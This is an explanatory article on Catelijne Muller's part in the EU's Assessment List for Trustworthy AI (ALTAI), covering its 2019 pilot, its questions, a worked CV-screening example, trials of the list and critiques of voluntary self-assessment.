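# Catelijne Muller and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)

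## How the list began, and Muller's part in the 2019 pilot

The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) is a voluntary set of questions that an organisation uses to check its own AI system against seven ethical requirements. The organisation also judges its own answers. An expert group appointed by the European Commission wrote the list. The group published a first version in its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019, tested it in a pilot during the second half of that year and published the final list on 17 July 2020.

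Catelijne Muller, a Dutch lawyer, belonged to that group and describes herself as co-lead of the list. She came from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), a body in which employers, workers and civil society advise the EU on policy. She sat in its Workers' Group, and in 2017 she had asked there for European standards on AI that were much firmer than a questionnaire.

### The 2017 opinion and human-in-command

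In September 2016 the EESC decided on its own initiative to write an opinion on AI, with Muller as rapporteur, the member who leads the drafting. The full committee adopted the text on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions, according to the Polish edition in the EU's Official Journal, the EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017). Muller and her colleagues identified eleven areas of concern, including safety, privacy, work, warfare and superintelligence. They thought talk of superintelligence was drowning out the debate about systems already in use, such as software that helps to assess mortgage applications or direct police work.

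Their main recommendation was a "human-in-command" approach. In the EESC press release *Artificial Intelligence*, Muller described it as one where "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". Under this approach, whoever runs a system must be able to control it, but people should first decide if, when and how AI enters daily life. That includes deciding which tasks to hand over, whether they want a machine to make medical decisions, and how much risk to their privacy or safety they will accept.

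In the opinion, the EESC turned that second decision into a policy demand. It wanted society to settle which decisions AI systems may and may not take, and when a human has to step in. It also asked that workers help design the systems they will use, so that they keep enough autonomy and control. Muller tied the idea to risk, according to *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, a report by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe. She said that where the risk is high, a human should take the decision, perhaps with a machine's help. Otherwise the machine may decide, provided that a human can explain its reasons.

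Two of the committee's other requests bear directly on what came later: an ethical code for developing and using AI, and a system of standards for verifying, validating and monitoring AI systems, possibly with a European certificate or label. The committee added that AI systems should be put into use only if they meet specific safety requirements, which policymakers, specialists, companies and civil society should set together. Muller drew a comparison with the European norms for food and household appliances, which bind the manufacturer, so even in 2017 she was thinking of something closer to product law than to a code of good conduct.

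In March 2018 three European commissioners announced that they would set up an expert group on AI. EU Reporter noted at the time that Muller welcomed the plan and said it took up the requests in the 2017 opinion. Muller and Schöppl (2022), in *AIA Q&A*, a paper for a hearing of the German parliament, went further and called the opinion "widely seen" as the point at which Europe turned towards trustworthy AI. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the expert group at the Commission, gave a different origin. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, started from an invitation by the European Council, where the heads of government meet, and named a statement by the Commission's standing ethics advisers as the group's first theoretical input. The two accounts are compatible. The opinion came early and its requests look a lot like what followed,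 but this does not show that the opinion caused it.

### The expert group and the seven requirements

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence first met on 27 June 2018. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) list Muller and Virginia Dignum, a professor, among those present. The two later founded ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, with Aimee van Wynsberghe, who was also a member of the group. The group had 52 members, including academics, company representatives, trade unionists and consumer advocates. Its rules required it to adopt documents by consensus, but any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent. According to Smuha, nobody did so for the Ethics Guidelines, although the members argued about long-term risks from more general AI until the last hour of their last meeting.

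The Commission first asked the group for Ethics Guidelines, addressed to people who build or use AI, and Policy and Investment Recommendations, addressed to EU institutions and national governments. It then extended the mandate to include a refined assessment list and a version of the Recommendations for particular sectors. For the sectors, the group picked healthcare and manufacturing.

In the Guidelines, which appeared on 8 April 2019, the group called AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. Starting from fundamental rights, it set out four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derived seven requirements from them. Officials condensed these in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), roughly as follows:

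- Human agency and oversight: the system should help people to make informed decisions, and people must be able to oversee it.
- Technical robustness and safety: it should be accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: its makers and users should protect personal data, look after data quality and control who has access.
- Transparency: people should know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, and should get an explanation of its decisions that suits them.
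- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system should avoid unfair bias and be accessible to everyone, and the people it affects should have a say throughout its life.
- Societal and environmental well-being: it should benefit people, future generations included, and do no needless damage to the environment.
- Accountability: somebody must answer for the system and its results, auditors must be able to examine it, and people whom it harms need a way to seek redress.

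Under the first requirement, the European Commission lists Muller's 2017 phrase, "human-in-command", as one of three ways to arrange oversight. The other two are human-in-the-loop, where a person can intervene in each decision, and human-on-the-loop, where a person monitors the system as it runs. The EESC had proposed human-in-command as the approach to AI as a whole. An organisation that reads it as one option among three can easily skip the question Muller put first, whether to use AI for the task at all.

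The group also deliberately left out advice on how to comply with the law from both the Guidelines and the list, although lawfulness is the first part of its definition of trustworthy AI. It assumed that organisations would meet their legal duties anyway.

### Why the Guidelines ended in a list of questions

By 2018 governments, companies and campaign groups had all published ethical principles for AI, and a firm looking for guidance could not easily tell which to follow or what following them would involve. Smuha writes that the group wanted to keep its voluntary guidelines from becoming an "empty PR-exercise". It therefore tried to work out, for example, what a developer should do to protect human autonomy, or which measures an organisation needs before it can call its use of AI transparent. The resulting assessment list turns each of the seven requirements into concrete questions about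 a particular system.

The group planned a checklist from early on. The slides for its October 2018 meeting in Helsinki, the European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), show a sub-group for a "Checklist based on Use Cases". The schedule in the slides was short, with a first draft due by 16 November and the finished checklist by 3 December. A public consultation on the draft Guidelines followed, and more than 500 people commented.

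The members had planned to try the questions on a few real uses of AI before releasing them, but they had only nine months to write the whole document and ran out of time. Smuha reports that they were sceptical about publishing the list by the deadline. They were also uneasy about using a single list for every kind of system. They could agree on seven requirements for all AI, but a hospital and a recruitment agency would not necessarily need the same questions. So they proposed testing the list in a pilot after publication, and the Commission agreed. The document the group published in April 2019 was finished except for the list, which appeared at the end as a draft.

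Smuha was an insider and writes as a defender of the process, which makes her praise for its "regulatory humility" somewhat less convincing. Her account of the missed test is more persuasive because it does not particularly flatter the group.

### How the pilot ran

The pilot opened on 26 June 2019 at a Brussels meeting of the European AI Alliance, an online forum that anyone could join and that had more than 3,500 members that summer. It closed on 1 December. (Andrea Renda, a member of the group, gave the European Parliament a closing date of 12 December, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, evaluation list to reopen in mid-December* (2019), but the Commission's pages consistently have the first.)

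Feedback reached the group in three ways. The widest was an online survey. Organisations registered, received a link by email and answered questions about the list as they worked through all of it. The survey had two questionnaires, one for technical and one for non-technical respondents, as DataEthics.eu explains in *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*. DataEthics.eu is a Danish organisation whose co-founder, Gry Hasselbalch, sat in the expert group.

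The second was a series of in-depth interviews with companies and public bodies that had volunteered. The European Commission's *News from the AI HLEG* (October 2019) mentions fifty planned interviews, meant to find out what difficulties people had applying the list in different fields. DataEthics.eu gives the same figure for the completed pilot. The third route was the AI Alliance, where practitioners could post comments and examples of good practice for the group to read.

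The published figures for the pilot count different things. When it opened, over 300 organisations had expressed interest, according to the Commission announcement that ran as AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019). By early October the group had received just over 100 completed questionnaires. A few days before the pilot closed, the law firm Reed Smith reported over 450 registrations in *Is your AI trustworthy?*. The European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* gives a lower figure, more than 350 stakeholders, for the people and organisations who took part. That total may well include interviewees and forum contributors, so dividing it by the number of registrations would not give a response rate for the survey.

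A turnout of 350 is respectable for a voluntary exercise with a long questionnaire, but organisations that sign up to test an ethics checklist probably care more about ethics than most. Danny Van Roijen, a reader of the October update, pointed out that the expert group had few members from the health sector and asked for an open process that would involve everyone with an interest.

The survey, interviews and forum collected opinions on whether people understood the questions, had time for them and found them suited to the system at hand. These opinions were good evidence for rewriting the list, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI used them that way. The group's website for the list, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the complaints under feasibility, content, structure and the relation to existing rules. The opinions are much weaker evidence that answering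 the questions makes a system safer or fairer.

The group did not treat the list as a substitute for law. On the day the pilot opened, it also published its Policy and Investment Recommendations, where, Smuha notes, it asked the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

### What Muller did

The clearest account of Muller's role is the biographical note in Muller and Schöppl, which describes her as co-lead of the assessment list and co-rapporteur of the Policy and Investment Recommendations. It lists Dignum and van Wynsberghe as co-rapporteurs of the Ethics Guidelines. *Advocating Responsible AI Policies Worldwide*, on ALLAI's website, is less precise, describing the three founders together as "co-rapporteurs" of the Guidelines and the assessment list. The two accounts are consistent if the website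 combines the founders' separate roles, with Dignum and van Wynsberghe leading on the Guidelines and Muller on the list. Both accounts come from Muller or her organisation.

The group's working papers from 2018 list her in a different role. The Helsinki slides, which use only first names, list "Cécilia & Saskia" as the rapporteurs for the checklist. Catelijne and Virginia appear under the Recommendations, in charge of a chapter on citizen engagement that had attracted little interest from other members. This supports Muller's claim about the Recommendations, though she was then rapporteur for only one of several chapters. ALLAI claimed even less in its June 2019 post, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, which said its founders were proud to have "contributed".

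Other people led the first checklist, at least at the start, but Muller may still have written parts of it. At the November 2018 meeting, the chairs told every member to join the core writing teams of two sub-groups, according to the slides in the European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018). The slides do not list each team's members. Judging by the dates, Muller most likely became co-lead later, perhaps when the extended mandate made the revised list a project of its own.

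The Commission's pages credit the pilot to the expert group as a whole and do not name the members who conducted the interviews, analysed the survey or decided which questions to cut. Muller was active in public at the time: ALLAI posted on 1 October 2019 about evidence she had given to a Dutch parliamentary committee on the digital future. But when the European Parliament heard about the pilot that autumn, Renda explained the timetable. Muller's claim to have co-led the list is plausible and nothing in these documents contradicts it, but they do not link her to any particular question, interview or revision, so the list is best treated as the group's collective work.

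## What the final list asks and how to use it

The expert group published the final list as a document and as a web tool. Barry O'Sullivan and his team at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics, University College Cork, built the tool (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They meant it as a prototype that would also show companies what such a list could do for them. It is still in use. Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud used it to assess the product recommender of a Norwegian marketplace for used goods (*Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, 2026).

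Lawyers at Covington pointed out in Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) that the voluntary list had no certification scheme, so a company had no formal way to show that it followed the list. The group also lets organisations skip questions or add their own to suit their sector. A company can therefore answer a third of the questions and truthfully report that it used ALTAI.

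### What changed after the pilot

In response to the complaints from the pilot, the High-Level Expert Group on AI shortened the list, removed overlaps, and put the questions into a clearer hierarchy. It made the wording plainer and more consistent, with fewer adjectives that readers could interpret differently. It also separated legal obligations from recommendations and added jumps, so that the answer to one question determines which others appear.

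The group did not say which complaints led to which changes, though some of the links are easy to guess. The list was probably shortened and given jumps for people who found the pilot version too much work. Legal requirements were probably separated from advice for people who could not see how the list related to existing rules. It is harder to tell what people disliked about the content, or which requests the group turned down.

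ALTAI keeps some of the pilot list word for word, including the main question on bias, which is whether the organisation has "a strategy or a set of procedures" to avoid unfair bias in its data and algorithms. The Ethics Guidelines included fundamental rights in the first requirement, human agency and oversight, but ALTAI makes them a separate step before all seven requirements.

Sources differ on how many questions the final list contains. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, an article about AI in hospitals, gives 63 questions in total, 12 of them on technical robustness and safety. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) count 21 in that section, presumably because they count some follow-up questions separately.

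### The questions in order

Before starting on the seven requirements, an organisation should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. This is a check of whether the system could infringe rights that people have under, for example, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Fundamental Rights*, the group suggests four questions for it:

1. Could the system discriminate against people because of their sex, race, age, disability or a similar characteristic?
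2. Does it respect the rights of the child?
3. Does it protect privacy and personal data in line with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law?
4. Does it respect freedom of expression and assembly? (A follow-up is whether it could limit someone's freedom to join a union.)

The follow-ups to the first question ask whether the organisation has processes to test and monitor for bias while it develops and uses the system, and to correct any bias it finds.

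Lawmakers often carry out such assessments for new legislation, but companies rarely do. ALTAI does not include a proper one, and a company can skip the assessment or do badly on it without much effect on its ALTAI score. Because companies rarely carry out these assessments, Radclyffe and colleagues had expected ALTAI to include a proper one and a bad outcome to lower the final result.

The first requirement, human agency and oversight, has one part on agency and one on oversight. In the first, the organisation considers whether people could mistake the system for a human, rely on it too heavily or find it interfering with their own decisions. In the second, it starts by stating whether the system is self-learning or autonomous, or overseen by a human-in-the-loop, a human-on-the-loop or a human-in-command. Later questions cover training for the people in charge, ways to detect and respond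 to harmful effects, and a "stop button" or another safe way to abort an operation.

ALTAI, like the Ethics Guidelines, lists human-in-command as one way to arrange oversight. Borg and colleagues describe it as wide oversight with the ability to deactivate the AI. They chose human-on-the-loop for the system they were assessing, an automatic emergency brake for cars. The Guidelines define human-in-command more broadly and include the decision not to use a system in a particular situation. But a team usually reaches this question after somebody has already decided to build or buy the system.

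Technical robustness and safety is the longest section. It covers security against attacks, general safety, accuracy, and reliability with fallback plans. One question is "Did you red-team and/or pen-test the system?", meaning whether anyone deliberately attacked it to find its weak points. Another is whether the organisation has a procedure for results in which the system has low confidence.

The privacy section is the closest to existing law. The organisation states whether it has taken the measures in the GDPR, such as appointing a data protection officer, and whether its developers built in people's rights to withdraw consent and have their data erased. A less obvious question is whether the organisation has considered how using non-personal data could affect privacy.

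Under transparency, one question is whether the organisation can trace which data the system used for a given decision. Another is "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" The user of a medical system may be the doctor, and the user of a recruitment system is normally the recruiter, so an organisation can answer yes without explaining anything to the patient or the applicant.

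The section on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness has the second-largest number of questions. They cover bias and accessibility, including whether the organisation has assessed if people with disabilities can use the interface. The section on societal and environmental well-being covers energy use, carbon emissions and work. One question is "Could the AI system create the risk of de-skilling of the workforce?" An organisation that answers yes then states whether it has done anything about the risk.

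The last requirement, accountability, includes questions on record-keeping and redress for people the system harms. It also includes a question on whether independent third parties can audit the system, which a company can answer yes to even if it has never invited an auditor.

### Completing the list

*How to complete ALTAI*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, recommends a mixed team with expertise in each of the seven requirements. Its examples are designers and developers, data scientists, procurement officers, staff who will work with the system, legal or compliance officers, and managers. Some of them may come from outside the organisation. The examples do not include the people the system makes decisions about, although the group says elsewhere that ALTAI promotes involving everyone with a stake, inside or outside the organisation.

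The team can move between the seven sections as it likes. A glossary, references to the Ethics Guidelines and text boxes with examples help explain the questions. If the team still does not know how to answer a question, the group suggests looking at the AI Alliance forum and then seeking outside counsel.

The questions in the web tool have three colours:

- White questions establish what kind of system it is.
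- Blue questions feed the recommendations that the team receives at the end.
- Red questions are for the organisation's rating of its own compliance.

*ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023) describes using the tool on three healthcare pilots for older people. Each section ends with a rating from 0 to 4, labelled "non-existing", "completely inadequate", "almost adequate", "adequate" and "fully adequate". The whole rating depends on the word "adequate", which is open to interpretation, even though the expert group had cut down on such adjectives.

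Some questions are multiple choice and others have a text box. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* warns that a bare yes or no is not enough, and says designers should justify choosing one safeguard over another. That is good advice for the team's own discussion, but written justifications may not affect the score, since Radclyffe and colleagues found no indication of how the tool uses written answers.

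When the team has finished, the tool draws a radar chart with one axis for each requirement and lists recommendations. The chart presumably plots the red ratings, though users cannot see how much each answer counts. The recommendations come from the blue questions. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* describes a system that scored lower on two requirements than on the other five but received no recommendations for either. This may be because the team gave low red ratings for those two requirements but answered all their blue questions in ways the tool treats as satisfactory.

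The advice is broad. Tokas and colleagues reproduce some of the recommendations the marketplace received. One of them, "Inform users as soon as possible if some new threats are detected", would suit almost any software. They could not trace the recommendations back to the answers behind them, which made it harder to decide which to act on first.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements, and its members accept no liability if somebody relies on the results. A guarantee would be hard to give, because the organisation supplies the facts and grades itself, and the results are confidential unless it chooses to share them. The group says the chart is only meant to help the organisation find areas for improvement, so using it in a sales brochure falls outside that purpose.

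### An invented example: screening CVs

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through a recruitment firm, and the firm's AI tool shortlists 300 of the men and 180 of the women. The rates are 30% and 18%, so a woman is 0.6 times as likely as a man to be shortlisted.

ALTAI has no threshold for such a ratio. Researchers on AI fairness often borrow a rule of thumb from US labour law, described in Communications of the ACM, that companies should hire members of protected groups at no less than 80% of the rate for white men. Applied to this shortlist, with men as the comparison group, the rule would require at least 240 women. The gap is large, and the firm ought to find out where it comes from. Missing that number does not prove that the tool is unfair, though, because the men and women who applied may have had different qualifications.

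Suppose the firm now answers honestly. The table shows six of ALTAI's questions on discrimination and bias, shortened. The first three come from the opening part on fundamental rights, and the other three come from the fifth requirement.

| Question | Answer | What lies behind the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could the system discriminate on grounds such as sex? | Yes | The firm has seen the ratio of 0.6 |
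| Do you have processes to test and monitor for bias? | Yes | The firm calculates the shortlisting rates every three months |
| Do you have processes to correct bias? | Yes | A committee can order changes to the tool, but it has not met yet |
| Do you have a strategy or procedures to avoid unfair bias? | Yes | The firm has a written policy, and the tool ignores names and gender |
| Did you consider how diverse and representative the data are? | Yes | A memo records that 80% of the CVs in the training data came from men |
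| Do you have a mechanism for flagging bias? | Yes | Recruiters can write to a special email address |

The last five answers would be the same if the tool shortlisted 50 or 300 women instead of 180. A "yes" to these questions records that a procedure exists or that somebody considered the matter, and the firm never has to enter what the procedure found. Only the first question is about the system's effect on people, but it is worded as whether the system "potentially" discriminates, and a cautious firm would answer yes for any CV-screening tool. That question is also part of the preliminary assessment, which hardly affects the score.

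Other questions in the fifth requirement deal more directly with outcomes. Judging by the recommendations that Rajamäki and colleagues received, these questions cover how the organisation defines fairness, whether it consulted the communities affected, and whether it has metrics to test its definition. The recruitment firm's tool fails if the firm defines fairness as equal shortlisting rates, but passes with the same 180 women if the firm defines it as ignoring gender. Under either definition, the firm can answer that it has a definition and a way to test it.

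The section ends with the red rating, which teams give themselves. A team that takes the 0.6 seriously might choose 1, "completely inadequate", but the tool would let another team choose 4 based on its yes answers.

The procedures are still worth having. Without the quarterly calculation, the firm would not know about the gap, and a firm that has to answer "no" on monitoring has learnt something useful. A firm can get more out of the list by writing the latest figure next to each "yes", with the name of the person who has to act on it.

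A shorter version of the list partly achieves this. In *An Abbreviated Assessment List*, Dignum, Nieves and colleagues (2021) at Umeå University in Sweden cut ALTAI down to 15 questions. Organisations score each of their answers from 0 to 2, and can give themselves a 2 only if they have dealt with the matter sufficiently and can provide evidence. The researchers add that the list does not fully measure a system's quality, and mainly reflects how well the organisation understands the issues and how much it cares about them. The recruitment firm, for instance, could claim a 2 on the first question, about rights such as non-discrimination, for a clear analysis that it can show to others, even if the result is 0.6.

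### How ALLAI guides organisations through the list

Muller's organisation, ALLAI, offers help with the list, starting with a three-hour masterclass on the Ethics Guidelines and ALTAI. The teachers are either members of ALLAI's board or advisory board, four of whom sat on the expert group, or specialists from a wider pool.

ALLAI will also guide an organisation through ALTAI. Its experts explain the background and goal of each question and, where necessary, adapt the question to the organisation's needs. Explaining the goal is probably the most valuable part. A recruiter who reads the monitoring question without guidance may see it as a box to tick. If an expert explains that the aim is to find and close gaps between groups, the recruiter is more likely to bring the figures to the meeting.

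The third service is adaptation to a whole sector. ALLAI says it offers this because the Guidelines are generic, while each sector has its own uses of AI and its own demands. It calls its method "proven" but gives no results to support this. For recruitment, an adapted list could include a question that ALTAI lacks: how do the shortlisting rates for men and women compare, and at what ratio will the firm stop using the tool? The group permits such additions.

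ALLAI presents all of this as its own programme. Muller is its president and presumably agrees with the approach, but it should not be read as a method she devised. ALLAI also stands to benefit from the idea that the list needs an expert guide, though it is not alone in thinking so. A working group of EU-funded projects reports in AI4Europe's *ALTAI assessment tailoring approach* that small companies, and even big ones, often find the list hard to apply and to fit to their sector. The group drew up its own framework, with extra descriptions of the questions and lessons from similar cases.

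## What users and critics found

Researchers who tried ALTAI on their own projects mostly found the questions worth asking, but many of the questions did not fit their systems, and acting on the results was even harder.

### Trials in cars, neuroscience and healthcare

Borg and colleagues worked through the list for SMIRK, a research prototype that uses radar and a camera to spot pedestrians and brakes if the car is about to hit one. To make the exercise more realistic, they invented a company that would sell the system to a carmaker. Two of the eight authors drafted the answers, two others revised them with more attention to ethics, and the other four checked them from an industrial point of view.

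Most of the questions applied, and the exceptions were largely about contact with people. Drivers deal with the whole car rather than just its braking system, so the authors left accessible interfaces and explanations of the system's limits to the carmaker. They also set aside every question on societal and environmental well-being. They mentioned predictions that self-driving vehicles will put truck drivers out of work, but thought that a supplier of driver assistance had only a marginal influence on this. That is a fair answer from one supplier, but if every supplier gives it, nobody in the industry will have addressed the question.

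The authors made three requests for the next revision:

- The expert group should write separate variants for the concept, development and operation of a system. The answers for SMIRK depended heavily on the stage: a first version that learned only from synthetic images raised no privacy concerns, while a later one would upload data from the car every night.
- Ethicists and engineers should adapt the list to each sector, as engineers have done with a general safety standard. One question asks for a definition of fairness, for example, but ALTAI does not propose any.
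- The group should remove repetition. Most of the accountability section overlapped with the sections on safety and transparency.

They concluded that SMIRK could comply with ALTAI, and that existing safety and security certificates would cover most of the technical work. But many of the answers describe what the invented company would do, such as hiring outside auditors and training all its staff in fairness. Because the company never had to carry out these plans, the study is a better test of ALTAI's questions than of how firms answer them.

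*Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research* (Stahl and Leach, 2022) describes a survey adapted from ALTAI and used in the Human Brain Project, a ten-year, EU-funded research programme with more than 500 people. After an ethics review in January 2021, the project had to explain how its AI met the criteria for trustworthiness. That autumn Stahl and Leach sent the survey online to every part of the project, and they analysed 115 of the responses. Of these respondents, 75 said they did not work with AI. Another 26 said their AI was not "significant", meaning that it was not designed to interact with people in a way that could affect them or society. The survey ended there for both groups, which left 14 people to answer the questions on ethics.

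| Could the AI system... | "Yes" answers out of 14 |
|---|---|
| do damage through a fault, an attack or misuse? | 8 |
| cause harm if its accuracy is low? | 8 |
| affect people's work? | 6 |
| affect human agency or autonomy? | 4 |
| produce discriminatory outcomes? | 3 |
| harm society or democracy? | 3 |
| affect privacy, personal integrity or data protection? | 2 |

In their written answers, several researchers left the safeguards to whoever would use the system later. One acknowledged that the data were biased towards certain regions but saw no issue of discrimination. Another, whose system had no ethics mechanism, wrote that ethics had entered its development "not at all", since the team was only training a neural network. Stahl and Leach concluded that the researchers knew the general concerns but often failed to connect them with their own work. Part of the problem was that the effects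 of a system still years from use are hard to predict.

Some of this may be due to the survey rather than to ALTAI. Stahl and Leach changed some questions, did no separate fundamental rights assessment and questioned people individually, whereas the expert group recommends a mixed team. A colleague from another field might have challenged that "not at all". They expect other projects to take the same shortcut, which seems likely. Stahl and Leach also let the researchers decide whether their work counted as significant AI, and 101 of the 115 dropped out at that point.

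Rajamäki and colleagues used the official web tool with three of the seven pilots in SHAPES, a European project on healthy ageing. One leader from each pilot answered the questions, and the researchers then held a workshop with that pilot's partners. The systems included a fall detector and an exercise programme that tracks the user's movements by camera. The partners found the tool reliable and easy to use, but they found its recommendations long, repetitive and hard to apply. The three pilots received 43 recommendations on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness alone, and the researchers eventually wrote a plainer list of their own.

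The scores were puzzling too. Technical robustness and safety had the worst result overall, yet two of the three pilots received no recommendations on it. According to Rajamäki and colleagues, higher scores go with more recommendations, the reverse of what most people would expect. With three pilots this could be a coincidence, but *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* also reports low scores without recommendations, for human agency and oversight and for societal and environmental well-being. These are probably the requirements that matter most to people working with an industrial system.

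The SHAPES partners found it difficult to persuade suppliers of AI tools to address the findings fully when no regulation required it. *Trustworthy AI in practice* (2024), a study of 34 AI practitioners, did not involve ALTAI but similarly found that half had not fixed the trustworthiness problems they discovered in their projects.

### The 2023 review and later tools

Radclyffe and colleagues reviewed the tool itself rather than trying it on a system. They were enthusiastic about much of it, saying that it moved the discussion from principles to procedures, covered almost every concern about AI, gave companies a place to start and turned the quality of governance into a number. The last compliment is the least convincing, because the team chooses its own score. The reviewers later raise the same objection, writing that one does not mark one's own homework.

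Radclyffe and colleagues' other objections are mainly that the score doesn't account for context. ALTAI applies the same standard to a start-up as to a multinational, and to a company running its first experiment as to one whose whole business depends on AI. It also doesn't adjust for risk, so a program that allocates seats on an aeroplane is held to the same standard as one that controls the flight. A start-up with a low but appropriate score would have good reason not to publish it. They wanted companies to be able to compare themselves with their peers, as they can with credit ratings, and wanted independent auditors to check AI systems as they check accounts.

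Later work only partly meets these objections. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* matches ALTAI's requirements with evidence a team should be able to produce, such as penetration-testing reports and logs of where the data came from. An auditor could inspect these documents, but someone would still have to appoint the auditor. In *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues draw on their work with AI teams and recommend keeping ALTAI as the core of an assessment, with three extensions.

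Other researchers were still repeating the complaints years later. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes criticism that ALTAI has no assessment criterion and leaves this to businesses. *E-LENS* (2025) repeats that ALTAI gives no guidance suited to an organisation's level of development. It also says the list lacks actionable recommendations, apparently citing Radclyffe and colleagues, although they had called the tool's recommendations "invaluable".

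Peer comparison may be the hardest of these requests to meet. It would require many organisations willing to share their results, which ALTAI keeps confidential by default.

### How many organisations use it

Neither the trials nor the reviews give a figure for this. The numbers from the 2019 pilot concern an earlier version of the list.

Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, gave the clearest push towards wider use of ALTAI. Its ethics guidance "strongly encouraged" applicants who use or develop AI to work with the list, and Stahl and Leach expected such requests to become normal in EU-funded research. They also noticed that nobody seemed to be collecting experience with the list, and suggested that regulators or a research centre such as Britain's Alan Turing Institute could do so.

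The Human Brain Project and SHAPES both had EU research funding and people already working on ethics. Ordinary companies have less incentive to complete the list or disclose a bad result, so these trials are a poor guide to how such companies use it.

### The case against voluntary self-assessment

Most of the sharpest criticism came in April 2019 and targeted the Ethics Guidelines. It also applies to ALTAI, because both are voluntary.

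The objection about marking one's own homework is that the people answering the questions have an interest in the result. Researchers could easily test this by having an independent team answer the same questions about the same system and comparing the ratings. Neither Stahl and Leach nor Rajamäki and colleagues did this. Borg and colleagues came closest with their four industrial reviewers, but the reviewers were co-authors of the study.

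Some critics thought the expert group that wrote the Guidelines also had a stake in the outcome. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, counted 23 company representatives among the group's 52 members, or 26 including lobbying associations, compared with ten organisations for consumer protection and civil rights. The digital-rights group Access Now, which had its own member in the expert group, complained of a business majority, though by this count business held exactly half the seats. Industry did not make all the cuts to the text. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Luciano Floridi and Muller's later co-founder Virginia Dignum, threatened to withdraw if a section on long-term risks stayed in.

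Another complaint is that nobody verifies the answers. In BEUC's *AI ethic guidance a first step* (2019), the European consumer groups BEUC and ANEC and the organisation Access Now supported the Guidelines but asked the Commission to review how authorities enforce consumer and fundamental rights, including through market surveillance. The expert group's answer is that it wrote the list for learning, and it described the pilot list as an occasion for continuing reflection rather than a set of boxes to tick. Access Now replied in *Laying down the law on AI* that such reflection has its place after an organisation has ticked all the boxes for law and human rights. The group's answer is a good one as long as the results stay inside the organisation, because a team may well be franker when no inspector will read its answers. But when a company shows its chart to customers, they have no way of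 knowing whether it is true.

The list also provides no remedy for people harmed by a system. "Ethics are not enforceable protections," said Ursula Pachl, BEUC's deputy director and a member of the expert group. She wanted to know who is liable when several companies are involved, and how people can defend themselves against automated decisions. The rejected applicants in the CV example could not use the recruitment firm's answers to challenge anything. Their options depend on the law, so no trial of ALTAI can settle whether they have a remedy.

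Defenders can reply that the law does not yet reach some systems. The expert group assumed that ethics could give guidance where legislation lags behind, and the lag can be long. Radclyffe and colleagues note that the internet cookie dates from 1994, while the GDPR took effect in 2018. Molavi Vasse'i (2019), in *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, thought the gap was smaller, since human rights law already binds states and, unlike the Guidelines, offers a method for resolving conflicts between rights. Both arguments have some force, because a voluntary list can help willing developers years before a specific law exists but has no effect on those who choose not to use it.

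The most famous criticism came from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the expert group. He accused companies of "ethics washing", which Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) describes as creating the illusion of action to stall real regulation. In an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called ethics debates "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy. He also thought the idea of trustworthy AI was nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy and a robust system makes an unethical company more effective.

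Metzinger had a personal grievance. He and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, had drawn up red lines that AI should never cross, including citizen scoring and the identification of people by facial recognition. According to Klöver and Fanta, the term "red lines" was removed after industry representatives pressed for this. But it is hard to dismiss Metzinger as merely bitter, because he also called the Guidelines the best text in the world on the subject.

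One of the two claims in his charge is that ethics documents serve as publicity. Access Now similarly worried that "Trustworthy AI" would become an empty brand name. Radclyffe and colleagues unintentionally show how this could work when they recommend ALTAI to industry: if a system fails after scoring well, the company can say that it did everything reasonably expected of it. The trials cannot show how common this is. That would require comparing companies' advertisements and sales documents with the assessments behind them.

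The other claim is that work on ethics delays legislation, and there is a little direct evidence for it. Klöver and Fanta report that the expert group interrupted its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the Guidelines on time. A tight deadline explains the interruption just as well as lobbying does.

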